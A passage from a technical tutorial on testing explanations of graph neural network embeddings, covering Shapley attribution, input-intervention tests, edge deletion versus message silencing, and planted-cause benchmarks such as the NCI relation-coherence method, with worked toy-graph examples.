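Shapley values can divide the whole 70 points. They add the groups in every possible order and average what each one contributes. For proximity, this gives

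$$\frac{55}{3}+\frac{60-20}{6}+\frac{65-45}{6}+\frac{20}{3}=35$$

The terms are for proximity being added first, after structure, after attributes, and last. This divides the credit fairly, in that the order no longer matters, but it doesn't show which features the encoder used. If the encoder were node2vec, which never receives any words, attributes would still get 25 points. Even their unique share of 10 could be real in the regression, because shared words might identify a community better than the chosen distance measure does.

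The opposite mistake is to conclude that an encoder ignores a feature because the feature's unique share is small. For the hub L in the ten-paper graph, with the same eight comparison papers as before, closeness alone explains 99.5% of the variance and the word "gene" alone explains 60%. Together they explain 99.5%, so the word's unique share is almost zero, even though the encoder only averages words.

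If the shared part is large, the comparison nodes can't separate the groups, and that part should be reported as shared. Adding nodes that break the pattern may help, such as close papers with different words and distant papers with the same words. If the graph has too few such nodes, only changing the input can separate the groups.

### 4. Change the input and recompute the embedding

If an explanation is right that an input keeps two nodes close, changing that input should move them apart. In the ten-paper graph, an explanation can fit the data well and still fail this test. The surrogate for L had a coefficient of 3.33 for closeness and 0.02 for "gene". We can compare its predictions for L and L2 with what we get when we edit the graph and average the words again.

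| Change | Predicted fall in cosine similarity | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge between L and L2 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Change L2's word from "gene" to "market" | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The surrogate expects the edge to matter far more than the word, when the word actually matters slightly more.

On a real graph, the effect of changing the inputs an explanation names should be compared with the effect of changing the same number of random inputs of the same kind, with as many random attempts as the explainer had. Nerini and colleagues test a whole ranking in a similar way, by removing inputs in the explainer's order and in many random orders and recording how often the explainer's order has the larger effect at each step. For an embedding, the effect could be measured by the distance the node moves or the share of neighbours it loses. The measure should match what the explanation claims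 and is best chosen before seeing the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria can rank the same explanations differently.

Some inputs make the test too easy. The weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues copies the latest value at the target location straight to its output. Any ranking that put this value first would have looked good, so they never removed it. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors, so the node's own attributes may also need to be left in place. Lucatelli and colleagues also removed inputs in order of size, and found that integrated gradients predicted the effect of removing a whole weather variable better than size did.

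With node2vec, which needs retraining after every change, the effect also has to be larger than the difference between two seeds.

**What removing an edge means.** In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish two ways to remove an edge. One is to delete it and recompute everything that depends on it, such as degrees and attention weights. The other is to keep the edge but set its message to zero. If we delete L1's edge to L, its embedding becomes the average of two words, (0.5, 0, 0.5), and moves by 0.24. If we only set the message to zero, the encoder still divides by three, so the embedding becomes (0.33, 0, 0.33) and moves by 0.33.

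Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting an edge and silencing its message give the same result for GNNs that simply add up the messages from a node's neighbours. For GCNs and a version of GAT, they built one ranking of edges with each operation and tested both rankings with both operations. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, the comparison between the rankings depended on the operation used for the test. In nine, each ranking did better when tested with the operation used to build it. These tests were on predictions for whole graphs, but the choice between deletion and silencing also exists for embeddings. Deletion is the right operation for asking where a paper would lie if it had not cited another, while silencing suits questions about what the encoder does with a message.

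**Graphs unlike those in training.** An encoder may behave unpredictably on a graph unlike those it was trained on. If removing half of a node's edges changes its embedding a lot, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual input. Some explainers create such graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that methods such as GNNExplainer give edges fractional weights, although the GNN may have been trained only on whole edges.

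One solution is to retrain the model on the altered graphs, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) does, but this tests a new encoder, which can learn to use other inputs with the same information. A small effect therefore no longer means that the original encoder ignored the input. Retraining also brings back the variation between seeds.

Replacing a paper's words with those of another real paper is often better than deleting them, and redirecting an edge is often better than deleting it, because these changes are smaller and more realistic. Redirecting one of L's edges to a distant paper changes L's proximity to other papers but keeps its degree, so it also helps separate the effects of proximity and degree, which a deletion would combine. Random changes of the same kind are still needed for comparison, because they are about as unusual as the chosen ones.

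If the credited input has no more effect than a random one, the explanation should not be used to predict what an edit would do. However, when two inputs carry the same information, removing either may change nothing, so both should be removed together before the explanation is rejected.

### 5. Try the method where the cause is known

The earlier tests check a particular explanation. The method that produced it can be tested on a graph with a planted cause, where the right answer is known in advance. For example, a tester can draw the edges at random and compute each node's embedding only from that node's words. A good method should then attribute the embeddings to the nodes' attributes. A harder version makes linked nodes increasingly likely to share words, to find how much sharing it takes before the method starts to attribute the embeddings to proximity instead.

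Planting a pattern in the graph and training a GNN on it is less reliable, because the GNN may not use the pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists several ways this can go wrong:

- The GNN has to distinguish patterns A and B, but it looks only for B and answers A by default.
- Part of a pattern is enough for the right answer, so the GNN ignores the rest.
- The GNN has not learned the task well.
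- A trivial rule, such as picking the nearest nodes, finds the pattern without reference to the GNN.

A correct explanation gets a bad score in the first three cases, while a useless one gets a good score in the last. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that on some existing benchmarks even a random node or edge can match the planted answer. The planted answer itself is therefore worth scoring with the intervention test. If changing the planted edges has no more effect than changing random ones, the GNN probably doesn't rely on them.

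### Planting the cause in the embedding

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Node Representation Interpretation through Relation Coherence*, avoid the problem of what a GNN learns by building the embedding directly. They choose one relation between nodes, such as shortest-path distance, and put the similarity of every pair into a matrix S. They then factor it as S = UΣUᵀ, where U holds the eigenvectors and Σ the eigenvalues, and use

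$$Z=U\Sigma^{1/2}$$

as the embedding. With all dimensions, and if no eigenvalue is negative, ZZᵀ = S, so the dot products between embeddings reproduce the chosen relation exactly. With fewer dimensions, they approximate it. A method for interpreting embeddings should then rank this relation above all the others.

Lin, Neville and colleagues used up to seven relations, including links, shortest paths, personalized PageRank and attribute similarity. They also proposed a method, NCI, which scores how well an embedding captures a relation by averaging two rates.

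- **Clustering.** Take a node, a second node that is similar to it by the relation, and a third that is not. Count how often the dissimilar node is farther away in the embedding by at least c standard deviations of the distances.
- **Smoothness.** Take several nodes that are all similar to the first, and count how often their order by distance exactly matches their order by similarity.

NCI needs no downstream task and, for most relations, no labels, although one of the seven compares the class labels of nodes' neighbours. The table shows how well three methods identified the planted relation. A method scores 1 if it ranks the right relation first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and its scores are averaged over the relations. Kendall's τ measures how well the order of the distances matches the order of the similarities. The third method trains a classifier to predict properties from the embedding.

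| Graph | NCI | Kendall's τ | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| CiteSeer | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Brazil (airports) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| USA (airports) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Photo (products) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Computers (products) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The classifier did badly, scoring about the same on Cora as a random order of the seven relations would on average (0.37). The lead over Kendall's τ is much less certain. If the scores come from single runs, both methods identified six of Cora's seven relations, and the method that scored 0.93 ranked its missed relation second, while the one that scored 0.89 ranked its missed relation fourth or fifth. The reported 39% average reduction in error also depends heavily on the Computers graph, where the error fell to zero. Without that graph, the average is 26%.

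To decide whether a score is better than chance, Lin, Neville and colleagues prove that the clustering rate for an unrelated embedding is at most 2/(2 + c²), or 0.67 for c = 1. This limit is loose. A random node is as likely to be nearer as farther, so the true rate can't exceed 0.5, and it is about 0.24 if the distances follow a normal distribution. An embedding can therefore capture a relation and still score below the limit, which weakens their conclusion that none of five models captured the degrees of nodes' neighbours on Cora and CiteSeer. Shuffling the embeddings, as in the first test, would give a more accurate baseline.

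Their other results fit what is known about these encoders. node2vec captured links best on the four graphs where similar nodes tend to connect, and GNNs usually captured attributes well. Averaged over relations, the score correlated at 0.83 with node classification accuracy and at 0.73 with link prediction performance. This would be useful for choosing an encoder before labels are available, but the correlations combine models from six graphs, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the graphs. The correlations within each graph come from only five models and vary widely. On Cora, the models that captured links best tended to be worse at predicting them (−0.63).

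### What success on planted data leaves open

A method that finds one planted relation may not be able to separate several, and most real embeddings contain a mixture of relations. A method can also succeed on easy data and fail on slightly harder data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in vectors of 100 dimensions and tested whether four types of sparse autoencoder could recover them. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as is typical of real data, the same type recovered 43%.

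In the harder case, the other three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, although all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Without the planted answer to check against, the 71% would have looked like success. A surrogate could similarly predict similarity well from the wrong features.

Similarly, He and colleagues note that some GNN explainers do well on artificial graphs with clear answers but are brittle on real data. A planted test is therefore most informative when the artificial graph resembles the real one in size, degrees, number of attributes and the tendency of similar nodes to link. Even then, the true cause in the real graph may be of a kind that nobody planted. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that real explanations may not be local structures, which is a problem for benchmarks built from houses,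 cycles and grids.
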